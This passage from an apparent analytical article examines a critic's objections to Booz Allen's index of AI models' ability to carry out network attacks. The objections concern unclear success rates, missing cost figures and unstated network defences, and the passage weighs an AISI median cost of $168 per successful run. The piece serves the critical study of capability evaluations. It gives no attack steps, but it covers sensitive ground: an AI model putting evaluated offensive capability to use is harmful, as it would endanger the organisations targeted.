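Sanabria's objections are about information readers need to interpret the scores. According to the text, one model completed the network attack in the first release and two did in an update less than a week later, but a chart seemed to show five. He worked out that a model probably has to succeed reliably to get full marks, and that only Mythos and GPT-6 Astra did so, while three others succeeded occasionally. A bank would want to know about those three. One was GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run, so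 no company can withdraw it from an attacker who already has a copy.

He also found no cost figures, and thought even a five-figure bill might put attackers off. AISI has since reported a median cost of $168 for a successful run on Zero Energy, which weakens this objection, although that figure is for a different network and a newer model. He also couldn't tell from the method whether the network had any security controls or staff to resist the attack, and assumed it had neither. If he is right, the index has the same limitation as AISI's ranges.

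Sanabria does not mention Booz Allen's commercial interest, which The Next Web raised separately, and his criticisms would apply equally to a university's index. His approach is probably the better way to question a test from a company that sells protection, because the commercial interest is a reason to look closely, but only the method can show whether the scores are wrong. OpenAI argues that the most useful evaluation reports specify the claim behind the test set-up. A "weapon" index implies a claim about real attacks. To support that claim, Booz Allen would need to publish the costs, the defences and each model's success rate.

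Outsiders will be able to check one of Booz Allen's claims. According to Sanabria, the firm estimated in September 2026 that all models would score very highly on both parts of the index within six months. A prediction like this helps to sell defences, but it could still be right. Booz Allen can rerun the tests by March 2027, and the results would be more convincing if someone with nothing to sell ran them too.
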